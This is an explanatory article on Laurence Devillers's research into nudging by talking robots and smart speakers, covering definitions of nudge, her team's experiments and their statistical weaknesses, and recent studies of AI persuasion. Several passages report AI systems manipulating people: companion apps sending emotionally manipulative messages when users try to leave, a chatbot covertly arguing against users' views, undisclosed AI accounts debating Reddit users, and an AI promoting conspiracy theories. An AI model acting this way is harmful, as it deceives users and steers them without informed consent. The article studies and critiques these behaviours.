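# Laurence Devillers on nudging by conversational machines and the standards meant to govern it

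## What Devillers means by a nudge from a machine

Laurence Devillers is a French computer scientist who studies emotion in speech and how talking machines influence their users. She is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University and a researcher at LISN, a computer science laboratory of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Her short Polytechnique Insights biography, *Laurence Devillers*, lists more than 200 publications and four books for general readers, the latest from 2026.

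Devillers came to the subject through engineering. Her 1992 thesis combined statistical Markov models with neural networks to recognise speech, according to Sorbonne University's portrait *Laurence Devillers*. From 2000 she worked on modelling emotion in the voice, which is part of affective computing, the field that develops ways to detect human emotions or simulate them in machines. In 2016 she turned to what systems do with the emotions they detect. She told the university that such machines can help people who are depressed or losing their autonomy, but that she had also come to see "the strong manipulative power of these objects", which call their owners by their first names and claim to love them.

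Devillers has investigated that worry in two research projects. RITM's *Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?*, a notice from an economics laboratory at Paris-Saclay, describes a collaboration between her speech team and the economists Grazia Cecere, Fabrice Le Guel and Serge Pajak. Their starting point was that nobody regulated or evaluated conversational agents (systems that talk with people in ordinary language) such as Google Home. The larger project is HUMAAINE, a research chair that Devillers holds with a grant of €595,084 from the French National Research Agency. According to RITM's *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*, the chair studies how to detect social emotions in the voice and how spoken nudges change behaviour, with particular attention to elderly people and young children. According to CCNE, France's national ethics committee, Devillers has also convened a European standards group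 on nudging by AI since 2021.

### The definition and its conditions

The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (2008) uses "choice architecture" for the setting in which people make a choice, and a nudge is any aspect of that setting that meets four conditions:

- It changes people's behaviour in a predictable way.
- It forbids no option.
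- It does not significantly change their economic incentives.
- They can avoid it easily and cheaply.

Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Nothing on the list concerns motive or honesty, so a supermarket that arranges its shelves purely for profit is also nudging its customers.

Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, finds the conditions too loose. Taken literally, the condition about incentives would let a 10,000-volt electric shock count as a nudge, because a shock is not an economic incentive. Hansen takes this objection from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. He revises the definition using a remark in *Nudge* that a nudge affects real people although a perfectly rational chooser would ignore it. For example, a shopper might be choosing between a laptop with 300 GB of storage for $400 and one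 with 200 GB for $300. A third laptop, with 250 GB for $450, is worse than the $400 one in both respects. Adding it should not affect the choice, but it makes the $400 laptop more popular, and it counts as a nudge because it works through a bias.

On this account, logical fallacies are nudges, but plain facts and sound arguments are not, because a rational chooser would respond to them too. Reminders are also nudges, because they influence a person by bringing a fact they already know to mind at the right moment.

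In *Sludge Audits* (2020), Sunstein prefers the original definition, under which a nudge is anything that steers people but leaves them free to go their own way, including warnings and disclosures. This breadth is reasonable for public policy but awkward for a talking machine. Such a machine's choice architecture consists largely of what it says, so almost any remark that predictably affects a decision becomes a nudge.

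### Good nudges, bad nudges and sludge

A nudge can also work against the person it steers. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, called activities that are essentially "nudging for evil" "sludge". Sunstein later distinguished how much friction a design creates from whether it does people any good. Automatic enrolment is easy whether it puts people in a good pension plan or a costly overdraft scheme, and he classes even the harmful overdraft enrolment as a nudge. An "are you sure?" prompt adds friction but can prevent a mistake. He reserves the word "sludge" for excessive friction, as when a subscription takes one click to start and a long telephone call to cancel.

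Devillers's team uses these terms a little differently. In *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*, Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022) credit Sunstein with a category of "sludges for good", such as waiting periods. Sunstein mentions that usage but does not adopt it. He defines sludge as bad and calls a useful waiting period a nudge. The difference matters for machines because a shopping assistant that makes the worst purchase the easiest one involves no sludge.

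### The wider wording of 2017

In June 2017 the engineering association IEEE approved a project to write a standard on ethical nudging, with Devillers as chair of the working group. The project's authorisation document, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), defines nudges by such systems as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions.

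IEEE's wording adds emotions as a target. By that definition, a robot that makes its owner feel guilty has already nudged them, whereas Thaler and Sunstein's definition requires a change in behavior. IEEE's definition also explicitly covers concealment, which suits a field concerned with influence that people do not notice.

The drawback is that this definition drops every limit in the older one. The influence need not be easy to avoid, and it may come with a bribe or a threat. A robot that openly suggests taking an umbrella and one that lies about the weather to keep its owner indoors are both nudging. Such a broad definition may be sensible for a standards group, since designers can't avoid the standard by saying that their product manipulates rather than nudges. But calling something a nudge no longer tells anyone whether to object to it.

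Devillers's laboratory work falls between the two. *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) adopts Thaler and Sunstein's definition and studies linguistic nudges, which are nudges made of words. It divides them into nudges based on emotion, such as a frightening passage about pesticides, and nudges based on reflection, such as a statement that electric cars cost at least 25% less to maintain. Hansen would not count the bare statement about maintenance as a nudge.

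### Six ways to nudge with technology

The team relies on *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019) for nudging techniques. The paper reviews 71 articles on human-computer interaction from 2008 to 2017 and sorts 23 mechanisms into six categories.

*Facilitate* nudges reduce effort and rely on inertia. When one organisation made double-sided printing the default, paper use fell by 15%. *Confront* nudges interrupt an action and raise a doubt about it. One browser plug-in held back each Facebook post for ten seconds, and several users rewrote or abandoned what they had typed. *Deceive* nudges distort how people perceive the options or their own experience. One snack website placed a withered apple beside a shiny one to make the shiny one more attractive, and one mobile game announced seven extra seconds that players did not really get.

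*Social influence* nudges use people's wish to conform. In one study, telling people that 98% of other participants had fully answered a question led more of them to disclose the information. *Fear* nudges evoke loss or scarcity, for instance by simulating a flood for people who might buy flood insurance. *Reinforce* nudges keep a behaviour in someone's mind through prompts, background signals or appeals to empathy. For example, an energy monitor shaped like a caterpillar breathes gently when a household uses power well and twists as if in pain when someone leaves a device on standby.

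Caraban and colleagues also asked whether users could perceive what each nudge was for and how it worked. Users could do so in 58 of the 74 examples, of which 39 prompted reflection and 19 worked on automatic behaviour. The other 16 (22%) were hidden from users and worked on automatic behaviour, and the review classes these as manipulating behaviour. That share doesn't show how common such nudges are in commercial systems, because the review covered research prototypes and left out articles about commercial techniques.

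### Four test cases

Some related terms need defining first. An argument offers reasons that the listener can weigh. Persuasion also includes appeals to feeling. Deception produces a false belief. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, though where it begins is disputed. Four invented cases show how much the definitions differ.

| Case | Thaler and Sunstein | Hansen | IEEE | Caraban and colleagues |
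|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smart speaker names one product first | Nudge | Nudge, if the order works through inertia | Nudge, if someone designed the order to influence | Facilitate |
| It states a true cost | Nudge, as Sunstein reads the definition | Not a nudge | Nudge, if meant to influence | Confront, if it reminds the buyer of a consequence |
| It states a false health risk | Fits the letter of the definition | The lie itself is not a nudge | Nudge | Fear, with deception |
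| A companion robot sounds sad when its owner leaves | Nudge, if leaving stays easy | Nudge, if the owner knows the sadness is simulated | Nudge | Reinforce, through empathy |

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker for batteries and hears one brand before two others at similar prices. No option has been removed and no price has changed, so this is close to the example of the fruit at eye level. Speech makes the nudge harder to avoid than it would be on a screen, where the whole list is visible. If the speaker stops after one brand, the listener has to know to ask for more. Hansen's test depends on why the order matters. A listener who reasonably assumes that the best match comes first is treating the order as information. Order alone may also have little effect. In one experiment that Caraban and colleagues report, listing the most secure wireless networks first had no effect until the designers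 added colour codes. If the brand has secretly paid for its place, the ordering is closer to manipulation, because the listener cannot see whose purpose it serves.

If the speaker correctly tells someone about to buy a heater that it will cost €200 a year to run, it gives the buyer an ordinary reason to weigh. Sunstein has written that providing information is certainly a nudge. Hansen replies that a rational buyer with limited information would respond to it too, so no bias is involved. Hansen's view seems better here because it separates honest advice from influence that exploits a weakness. But true statements can still mislead, as when a speaker gives running costs only for a rival brand's products.

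The false health risk exposes a gap in the original definition. A speaker announces that the local tap water damages the kidneys, then offers to order bottled water. It forbids nothing and changes no price, and the listener can refuse with one word, but that means little when the listener does not know there is anything to refuse. Under Hansen's test, the lie needs no bias to work, because it corrupts the listener's information. A perfectly rational listener with good grounds to trust the speaker would also buy the water. The lie is deception, and therefore manipulation, so "nudge" is too mild a word for it. An alarmed tone of voice, however, could be a nudge on top of the lie.

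The sad robot is the hardest case and the closest to Devillers's own concerns. The owner can leave and pays nothing for doing so, but the robot makes leaving feel slightly worse. If social sanctions count as incentives, as Hansen thinks they should, the robot's display would stop being a nudge if that feeling were strong enough. Devillers uses the phrase "pseudo-affective objects" for machines that display emotions, and an owner who knows that the robot feels nothing has no reason to stay for its sake. If the owner stays anyway, the sound has triggered an automatic response. An owner who thinks the robot is lonely has been deceived. It is debatable whether the display manipulates an owner who knows the robot feels nothing, since people also enjoy films that make them cry.

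This case closely resembles real ones. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied companion apps such as Replika and Chai. Harvard University's 2026 summary of the research describes emotionally manipulative messages that appear when users signal that they are about to leave.

### What an AI system may change

A cafeteria manager arranges the fruit once, for everyone, and any visitor can see the arrangement. A conversational agent can choose different words for each listener and change them after each reply. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, contrasts this personalised, adaptive pitch with a billboard, whose profit motive is plain to everyone. Devillers's research suggests that an agent could also adapt to the emotion in the user's voice. The operator can log every conversation, so The Tyee's *AI Chatbot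 Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026) goes too far in warning that messages written for one individual leave no trace. But outsiders have no common display to inspect, and would have to compare many users' conversations to find a pattern.

A machine in the home can also repeat a nudge every day for years. The older research hardly tests whether small effects add up over that time. Caraban and colleagues could isolate the effect of a nudge in 50 studies, and only seven of those lasted longer than a month. The results they describe are also mixed. The double-sided printing default still worked after six months, but lost its effect as soon as people moved to new printers with a single-sided default. Twinkling lights that led office workers to the stairs kept influencing them for eight weeks, even when a wiring fault switched the lights off.

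The last change is that a nudge may have no human author. Someone decided where to put the fruit, but a company may train a chatbot built on a language model to keep conversations going, and the chatbot may then produce a plaintive goodbye that no employee wrote or approved. IEEE's definition covers influence "designed" to affect the user, so it includes this message only if designing the training goal counts as designing the words. Thaler and Sunstein's definition avoids this problem because it requires a predictable effect but not an intention. The problem doesn't arise in Devillers's experiments because her team wrote the machines' lines in advance.

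## Experiments with robots and smart speakers

Between 2020 and 2024, Devillers's team published three experiments in which a robot, a smart speaker or a person tried to change a participant's answer. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, and the smart speaker was a Google Home. All three were Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous.

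This method lets researchers give a machine and a human the same lines, so any difference in effect should come from the speaker. It can't show whether a machine could come up with persuasive words on its own. The team's machines were scripted, and in the last experiment they could not answer participants' questions. Today's voice assistants run on language models and can reply to an objection, so these results concern an older kind of machine.

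### Children and marbles

*Nudges with Conversational Agents and Social Robots* (Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment the team ran in July 2019 with 91 children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school in France. Each child talked for about eight minutes to the robot, the smart speaker or a doctoral student from the project.

The main task was a dictator game, which economists use to measure generosity. Each child received some marbles and chose how many to give to an unnamed classmate, who had no say. The robot, speaker or student then tried twice to shift that choice by anchoring, which means mentioning a number to draw the child's own number towards it. One attempt used a peer effect, and the other was phrased in the first person. Next came a question that tested the child's trust and a quiz about video games. Afterwards the researchers explained to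 the children how the robot worked.

The team measured how much closer each child came to the suggested number. If *b* is the child's number before the nudge, *a* the number after it and *v* the number suggested, the measure is |*b* − *v*| − |*a* − *v*|. Dividing this by |*b* − *v*| gives the share of the gap that the child closed. For example, a child who offers three marbles, hears "seven" and then offers five has moved two marbles closer and closed half the gap.

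The full paper, a chapter in D'Haro, Callejas and Nakamura's *Conversational Dialogue Systems for the Next Decade*, gives these results:

| | Adult | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| Changed their choice after the first nudge | 15 (48%) | 12 (41%) | 19 (61%) |
| Changed their choice after the second nudge | 7 (23%) | 17 (59%) | 19 (61%) |
| Average share of the gap closed, first nudge | 12% | 30% | 26% |
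| Average share of the gap closed, second nudge | 19% | 43% | 46% |

Ali Mehenni and colleagues conclude that the machines influenced children more than the adult did on both attempts. For the first attempt, this conclusion depends on the measure, because the robot changed fewer children's choices than the adult did, although the choices of children who talked to it shifted more on average.

The second nudge gives clearer evidence. Of the 60 children who talked to a machine, 36 changed their choice, compared with 7 of the 31 who talked to the adult. The paper contains no significance tests, but a standard comparison gives a p-value of about 0.001, meaning that a gap at least this wide would turn up about once in a thousand such experiments if the adult and the machines were equally influential. The same calculation for the first nudge gives about 0.8, so that gap could easily be chance.

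Even the second result compares two machines with only one doctoral student, and a different adult might have done better or worse. The nudges also didn't make the children noticeably more generous or selfish overall. The average gift went from 4.6 marbles to 4.7 and then to 4.4.

The economists on the project, Fabrice Le Guel, Théo Marquis and Serge Pajak, analysed the same game. In an abstract that Université Paris-Saclay published for a 2021 conference, they also report that the nudges worked less well when the adult delivered them. Their analysis supports the first one but is not a replication, because it uses data from the same school experiment. Marquis (2024) still listed the paper as a draft in a CV.

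*Children conform, adults resist* (2018), by Anna Vollmer, Tony Belpaeme and colleagues, provides independent evidence. The study used the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people judge which lines match in length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. According to Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure*, 43 children aged 7 to 9 took the test one at a time, at a table with three small humanoid robots. The University of Plymouth reports that children scored 87% when alone and 75% with the robots, and that 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer, or about 18 or 19 of every 100 answers overall. Adults often followed human peers but largely resisted the robots. Euronews (2018) reported the team's caution that adults might respond differently to larger and less cute robots.

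Vollmer's experiment supports the view that robots can sway young children, even when the children can see the right answer. But it doesn't support the French team's ranking, because the university's figures compare children among robots with children alone, not with children among human peers. Three robots giving the same wrong answer also put more pressure on a child than one voice suggesting a number of marbles.

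Ali Mehenni and colleagues also wanted to use the school recordings to build an agent that would detect a listener's state and learn which nudges worked best on that person, partly to make people aware of how others might misuse such a system. They trained classifiers on the sound of the children's voices. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.82 at telling polite speech from colloquial speech, but only 0.56 at sorting emotions into positive, negative and other. The human emotion labels were also less reliable than the two annotators' good agreement suggests, because the team calculated agreement only on the 134 of 412 segments that both had labelled. On this evidence, a machine of that period could not reliably identify a child's emotions from their voice. Ali Mehenni continued the project in a doctoral thesis, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), on an agent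 capable of personalised nudges.

### A first attempt with adults

In December 2021 the team tried a similar comparison with adults. Kalashnikova and colleagues recruited 49 French speakers at the Collège des Bernardins, a research centre and cultural venue in Paris. The robot, the smart speaker or a woman from the team asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt five ecological habits:

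- making their own cleaning products
- using tote bags
- buying an electric car
- taking the train instead of a plane
- replacing some of the meat they ate

After some distracting questions, the agent asked for the ratings again, this time adding a remark for or against each habit. Some groups heard three favourable remarks and two unfavourable ones, and the others heard the reverse. Three agents and two mixtures of remarks made six groups of about eight people each.

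Kalashnikova and colleagues report means and standard deviations but no significance tests. Their groups of eight are too small to support their suggestion that a machine "can influence participants to the same degree as a human agent". If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of about one point, which is typical of these data, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' average changes is about one point in either direction. In the study, 22 of the 30 average changes were smaller than half a point. The human could have been twice as influential as the robot, or half as influential, and the results might have looked much the same. To show that two agents are equally influential, researchers have to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

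The measure used to compare the agents is also poor. The team took a higher standard deviation of the changes to mean that more people had changed their minds. But standard deviation measures how much the changes differ from one another, so it would be zero if a robot persuaded every listener to move up by exactly two points.

Some of the groups differed before any nudge, in one case by more than a point in their first ratings for tote bags. Some results were also odd. After the human agent argued against home-made cleaning products, willingness to make them rose by a full point on average. Kalashnikova and colleagues warn that their subgroup results are "just tendencies".

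They also observe that their nudges appealed to reflective thinking, and that nudges aimed at automatic responses might work better. They suggest that a reflective nudge may leave people room to decide for themselves, whereas the other kind would simply manipulate them. By that standard, these experiments mostly tested the less worrying kind of influence.

### The larger study

For their 2024 study, Kalashnikova and colleagues recruited 98 adults in Paris and added two topics, electric scooters and French green beans. Participants first rated their willingness on paper. They then talked to the robot, the smart speaker or one of three women from the team, who read the same script. After small talk and some hypothetical choices, the agent made a remark about each habit and asked the participant to give a new rating aloud. This time each participant heard either favourable or unfavourable remarks.

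Several of these remarks are closer to arguments than to nudges. The unfavourable one about green beans begins with the claim that French soil does not suit them, followed by "Farmers must use many pesticides, which can enter your body" and a warning of cognitive and respiratory illness. The team counts this as an emotional nudge, but it gives reasons for buying something else, so by Hansen's test its content is not a nudge. The argument is weak because it leaves out whether growers abroad use fewer pesticides.

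The favourable remark about the same beans is a better example of a nudge. It praises local farming and then flatters the listener: "Your answers indicate that you are already one of the most responsible citizens." Since the team wrote this line in advance, the agent presumably used it whatever the listener had answered. The compliment may make refusing French beans feel awkward, though it gives no reason to buy them.

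A changed rating in this study can therefore mean that someone responded to flattery or fear, or that they believed what they heard. Ratings changed significantly after four of the eight emotional remarks and one of the six factual ones. With so few remarks, each about a different habit, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The p-values below, used to compare the agents, come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether changes in the ratings tend to go in one direction.

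| Habit | Human | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green beans | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| Electric car | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| Tote bags | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Train | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Home-made cleaning products | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Plant protein | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

Ratings shifted significantly (p < 0.05) on four habits with the human, two with the robot and two with the smart speaker. Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that the human influenced answers to more questions than either machine. They suggest that people may trust humans more, or feel freer to discuss a disagreement with them.

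### Emotion in the voice

Annotators also labelled participants' recorded speech using a set of 17 emotions. People whose ratings changed sounded less confident during the small talk, before any nudge (p = 0.004). They sounded more interested once the nudges began (p = 0.01) and more embarrassed at the end (p = 0.04).

The finding about confidence bears on Devillers's concerns because a machine that could detect uncertainty in people's voices could be used to select whom to pressure. But the finding is fragile. Kalashnikova and colleagues report six results with p-values below 0.05, but they tested 17 emotions at five stages of the conversation, and about four of those 85 comparisons would fall below that threshold by chance.

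The choice of recordings adds to the doubt. The team annotated recordings of only 73 of the 98 participants, selecting people who had changed at least two ratings or had changed one by at least two points. This excluded the people who changed least, who would have been the natural comparison group. Yet the paper describes 22 of the selected people as not having changed their ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the selection rule.

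The differences between agents are much clearer. During the nudges, people sounded more irritated with the smart speaker than with the human (p ≈ 0.000002). They were more interested in the robot than in the human at first, but they hesitated more with it and had lost interest by the time the nudges came. They also talked more to the human, averaging about 51 turns of seven seconds each, compared with 36 turns of four seconds with the robot. Kalashnikova and colleagues attribute the negative emotions to disappointment with machines that could not answer questions. If so, the human's apparent advantage may partly reflect how limited the scripted machines were, and a machine that converses well might not have the same disadvantage.

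The annotations also contributed to a longer project on recognising nudges automatically in speech, the subject of Kalashnikova's doctoral thesis, *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* (2024).

### Which agent was stronger?

It is fairly clear that people's ratings changed. When the team grouped the results by habit and type of remark, 5 of 14 tests were significant, and all five would remain significant at a much stricter threshold. It is less clear that the nudges caused the changes, because no control group gave both ratings without hearing a nudge in between. People often answer differently when asked again, and here they gave the first rating on paper and the second aloud, with two members of the team in the room.

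Kalashnikova and colleagues suspect that participants had exaggerated their green habits on paper to look like good citizens. The unfavourable remarks may then have made it acceptable to admit to doing less. If so, the conversation changed what participants were willing to say but may not have changed their views.

The scooter results show why a control group matters. Ratings changed significantly after both the favourable and the unfavourable remark, but the paper does not give the direction or size of either change. The favourable remark was a joke about a scooter accident and the unfavourable one described an accident, so both may have put people off scooters. People may also have answered differently the second time whatever remark they heard.

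The green bean question may also have changed between the two ratings. The paper's example of the written question is about beans imported from abroad, but the question in the printed scripts is about beans grown in France. Kalashnikova and colleagues state that they used the same questions both times, so this may be an error in the write-up. If it is not, some of the change in ratings comes from the change in the question.

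Counting significant results is also a poor way to compare agents, because a p-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the effect. If the human and the robot each shifted ratings by half a point, the result could be significant for a group of 45 and not for a group of 20. Kalashnikova and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were unbalanced but do not give the number of people who talked to each agent. The comparison also appears to combine people who heard favourable remarks with people who heard unfavourable ones. If so, an agent that raised ratings in the first group and lowered them in the second could seem to have had no effect.

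Seven habits and three agents make 21 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of at least one result below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Only the robot's result on green beans (p = 0.0001) and the smart speaker's on scooters (p = 0.0005) pass. None of the human's results do, although the human led the original count.

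Bonferroni is a strict correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which accepts a small proportion of false positives, would keep five results: two for the human, two for the robot and one for the smart speaker. The ranking therefore depends on the correction used. The two results that pass Bonferroni concern green beans and scooters, the habits whose questions are the most doubtful.

The study does not show which agent influences people more. To find out, researchers would need to compare the size of the changes directly, using equal groups and a control group that hears no nudge.

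## The claim that talking machines can steer people unnoticed

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Devillers argued in several places that a talking machine can influence people without their knowing it. In La Tribune's podcast *Le robot, mon ami ?*, she gave the example of someone who asks a Google Home for a pizza. The device orders one from a particular restaurant, and the customer has no way of knowing whether the restaurant paid for the order. She added that no law at the time required anyone to audit such systems. (The podcast transcript is dated July 2018, but the speakers discuss the Covid lockdown.)

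Devillers thinks the speed of conversation makes people easier to steer unnoticed. She uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A spoken remark invites an immediate reply, so people answer intuitively before they have considered whether the remark is true.

Her articles and interviews from that year rest on four premises:

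- People respond to a talking machine as they would to a social being.
- Speech reveals emotions that a system can detect and use.
- A system can adapt its influence to one person over time.
- People do not notice.

She concludes that such machines can change what people do without their informed consent. In the pizza example, the customer accepts the machine's choice without knowing who paid for that choice. The machine doesn't need to detect emotion or have a long history with the customer. Detecting emotion and adapting to one person might make the influence stronger, but her conclusion could be true without those premises.

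### Machines as social beings

In DirectIndustry e-magazine's *Interview. Should We Fear Smart Robots?* (2020), Devillers said that people who hear a machine speak assume it understands them. She also relies on the "media equation", Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 theory that people unconsciously apply social rules to machines.

Devillers's own fieldwork complicates this claim. When her team tried out the robots Nao and Pepper with about fifty nursing-home residents, whose average age was 85, the residents were curious and amused but did not think the robots understood them. Devillers told La Tribune that she had seen little confusion between machines and people. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron replied in the same debate that the danger is familiarity rather than confusion. People may know that they are talking to a machine and still become as familiar with it as with their relatives,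 and then stop looking critically at what it says. This is a better version of the premise because it doesn't require anyone to mistake a machine for a person.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, found some support for this claim in text chats with 480 people in Japan. One AI agent urged the participant to eat more healthily. In some groups, a second agent named Yuu joined the participant's side of the conversation and raised doubts. Participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu was then persuaded, especially if they had chatted with Yuu beforehand, and less when Yuu was not. The interface labelled Yuu a "dialogue agent", so people were apparently conforming to something they knew was a machine. But participants had first practised judging whether an agent had changed its mind, which may have made them pay more attention to Yuu than they would in ordinary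 use.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that suggest the opposite. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said there was little point in trying to change an AI's mind because it has no real opinions or its position is fixed.

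If Tomaino is right, a machine can be more persuasive because people do not treat it as a social being. This weakens Devillers's explanation but not her conclusion. It also casts doubt on the common remedy of telling people that they are talking to a machine, since that might lower their guard.

### Reading emotion in the voice

The two disputes about emotion recognition concern its accuracy and what the software measures. Devillers divides emotion into a feeling, a bodily reaction and an outward expression, and a microphone picks up only the expression. People hide or exaggerate their emotions to suit the company they are in, and the customs for doing so vary between groups. Researchers also usually train classifiers on labels from human listeners, so a classifier learns to predict how a listener would label a voice, which may not match what the speaker felt.

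Devillers has been both sceptical and optimistic about emotion recognition. She told La Tribune, when discussing software that analyses faces, that emotion recognition generalises poorly and makes many errors, and she repeated other researchers' question about what use a system is if it is wrong 30% of the time. In the same year she wrote that machines might soon detect people's unease, stress and perhaps some of their lies. Her own team's results support the sceptical view, since its best classifier scored only 0.56 on children's emotions.

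An unreliable detector could still be useful to a seller, so its errors are only weak reassurance. Suppose a company has one sales pitch for anxious listeners and another for calm ones, and half its listeners are anxious. If the right pitch persuades 12% of people and the wrong one 8%, choosing at random persuades 10%. A detector that is right 70% of the time raises this to 10.8% (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 8). That hardly changes the risk to any one listener, but over a million conversations the company makes 8,000 more sales. These figures are invented and are not evidence that such a system works.

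The company may not need to detect emotion at all. It could simply record which wording leads which customers to buy.

### Adapting to one person

A conversational machine can adapt its replies to what someone has just said. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a team led by Kobi Hackenburg compared the persuasiveness of AI conversations and single AI-written messages on British political issues. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message with one model and 52% more with another, a gain of about three points on a 100-point scale in each case. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

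Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that all their AI messages shifted attitudes, but they found no evidence that targeting a message to the individual, or letting people discuss it with the AI, had "much more persuasive effect" than one generic message. The two findings on conversation may be compatible, because three points is not a large gain. The result on targeting counts against the idea that a system becomes far more persuasive once it has information about the person it is talking to.

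Both studies concern arguments about politics. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) tested something closer to a nudge, namely whether a text chatbot could make people more likely to stick with an existing option by giving them a demanding task first. Their 756 participants did either a simple or a complex task and then faced a decision about a budget, an investment or a job. After the simple task, the results matched earlier research on this bias in two of the three decisions. The complex task shifted the effects in the predicted direction, but the bias was significant in only one case. A chatbot that tires people out before offering a default may therefore make them more likely to accept it, though the evidence is thin.

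None of this work followed one system as it learned about one person over months. Such long-term learning is the part of the premise that matters most for a machine in the home, and it is supported by the least evidence.

### What people fail to notice

In the pizza example, the customer knows that the speaker is a machine and fails to notice only whose interests it serves. People can also fail to notice that they are talking to a machine, that it is trying to persuade them, or that what it tells them is false.

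In 2020, Devillers herself doubted that people missed much, telling La Tribune that she had met few people who had been fooled by these systems. She said the machines were not yet intelligent enough and people could learn to catch them out. That reassurance is much less convincing now. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyse an experiment in which AI accounts debated Reddit users without disclosing that they were AI. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash.

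People are also poor at spotting false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI was told to argue either for or against the theory, and it shifted beliefs in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and came away trusting AI more than those who heard the case against. Later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

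In these conversations the AI argued openly for a position. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Costello's experiment falls somewhere between persuasion in this sense and manipulation, because participants could inspect the AI's reasons but often could not tell which were false.

### Hidden and open persuasion compared

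The most direct test of hidden influence is an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave one group a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

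| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

This is strong evidence against the fear that an ordinary chatbot could quietly reverse its users' political views in a couple of months. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

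People may have heard very few of the covert arguments, so the result does not show that they noticed and resisted them. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and each of those users shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, the average for the whole group would still be 0.034. Whether people resisted the arguments or rarely heard them hardly matters to someone worried about elections, who cares about the average shift. But it matters a great deal for Devillers's argument, because some machines have an opportunity to influence their users every day.

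The figure for open persuasion is in line with other recent work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who exchanged text messages with an AI or a human without being told which. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted agreement with political statements by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7p.

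The AI's advantage over champion debaters seems to have come from the quantity of text it produced, so its success in open debate does not show that it could persuade people covertly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A covert persuader cannot use the same method, because someone asking about recipes would soon notice dozens of claims about tax policy.

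The participants had also agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and were paid for their attention, whereas ordinary users come to a chatbot for other reasons.

The effects of open persuasion also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect in the political experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues faded at the same rate, about three points would remain. Covert influence would presumably fade as well once it stopped, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could keep influencing them.

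A machine may also lean one way without being told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that simply gave information. The instructions sharply increased persuasion, while the models' default slant had no detectable effect. An unintended bias therefore looks less worrying than a deliberate instruction to persuade, at least in politics.

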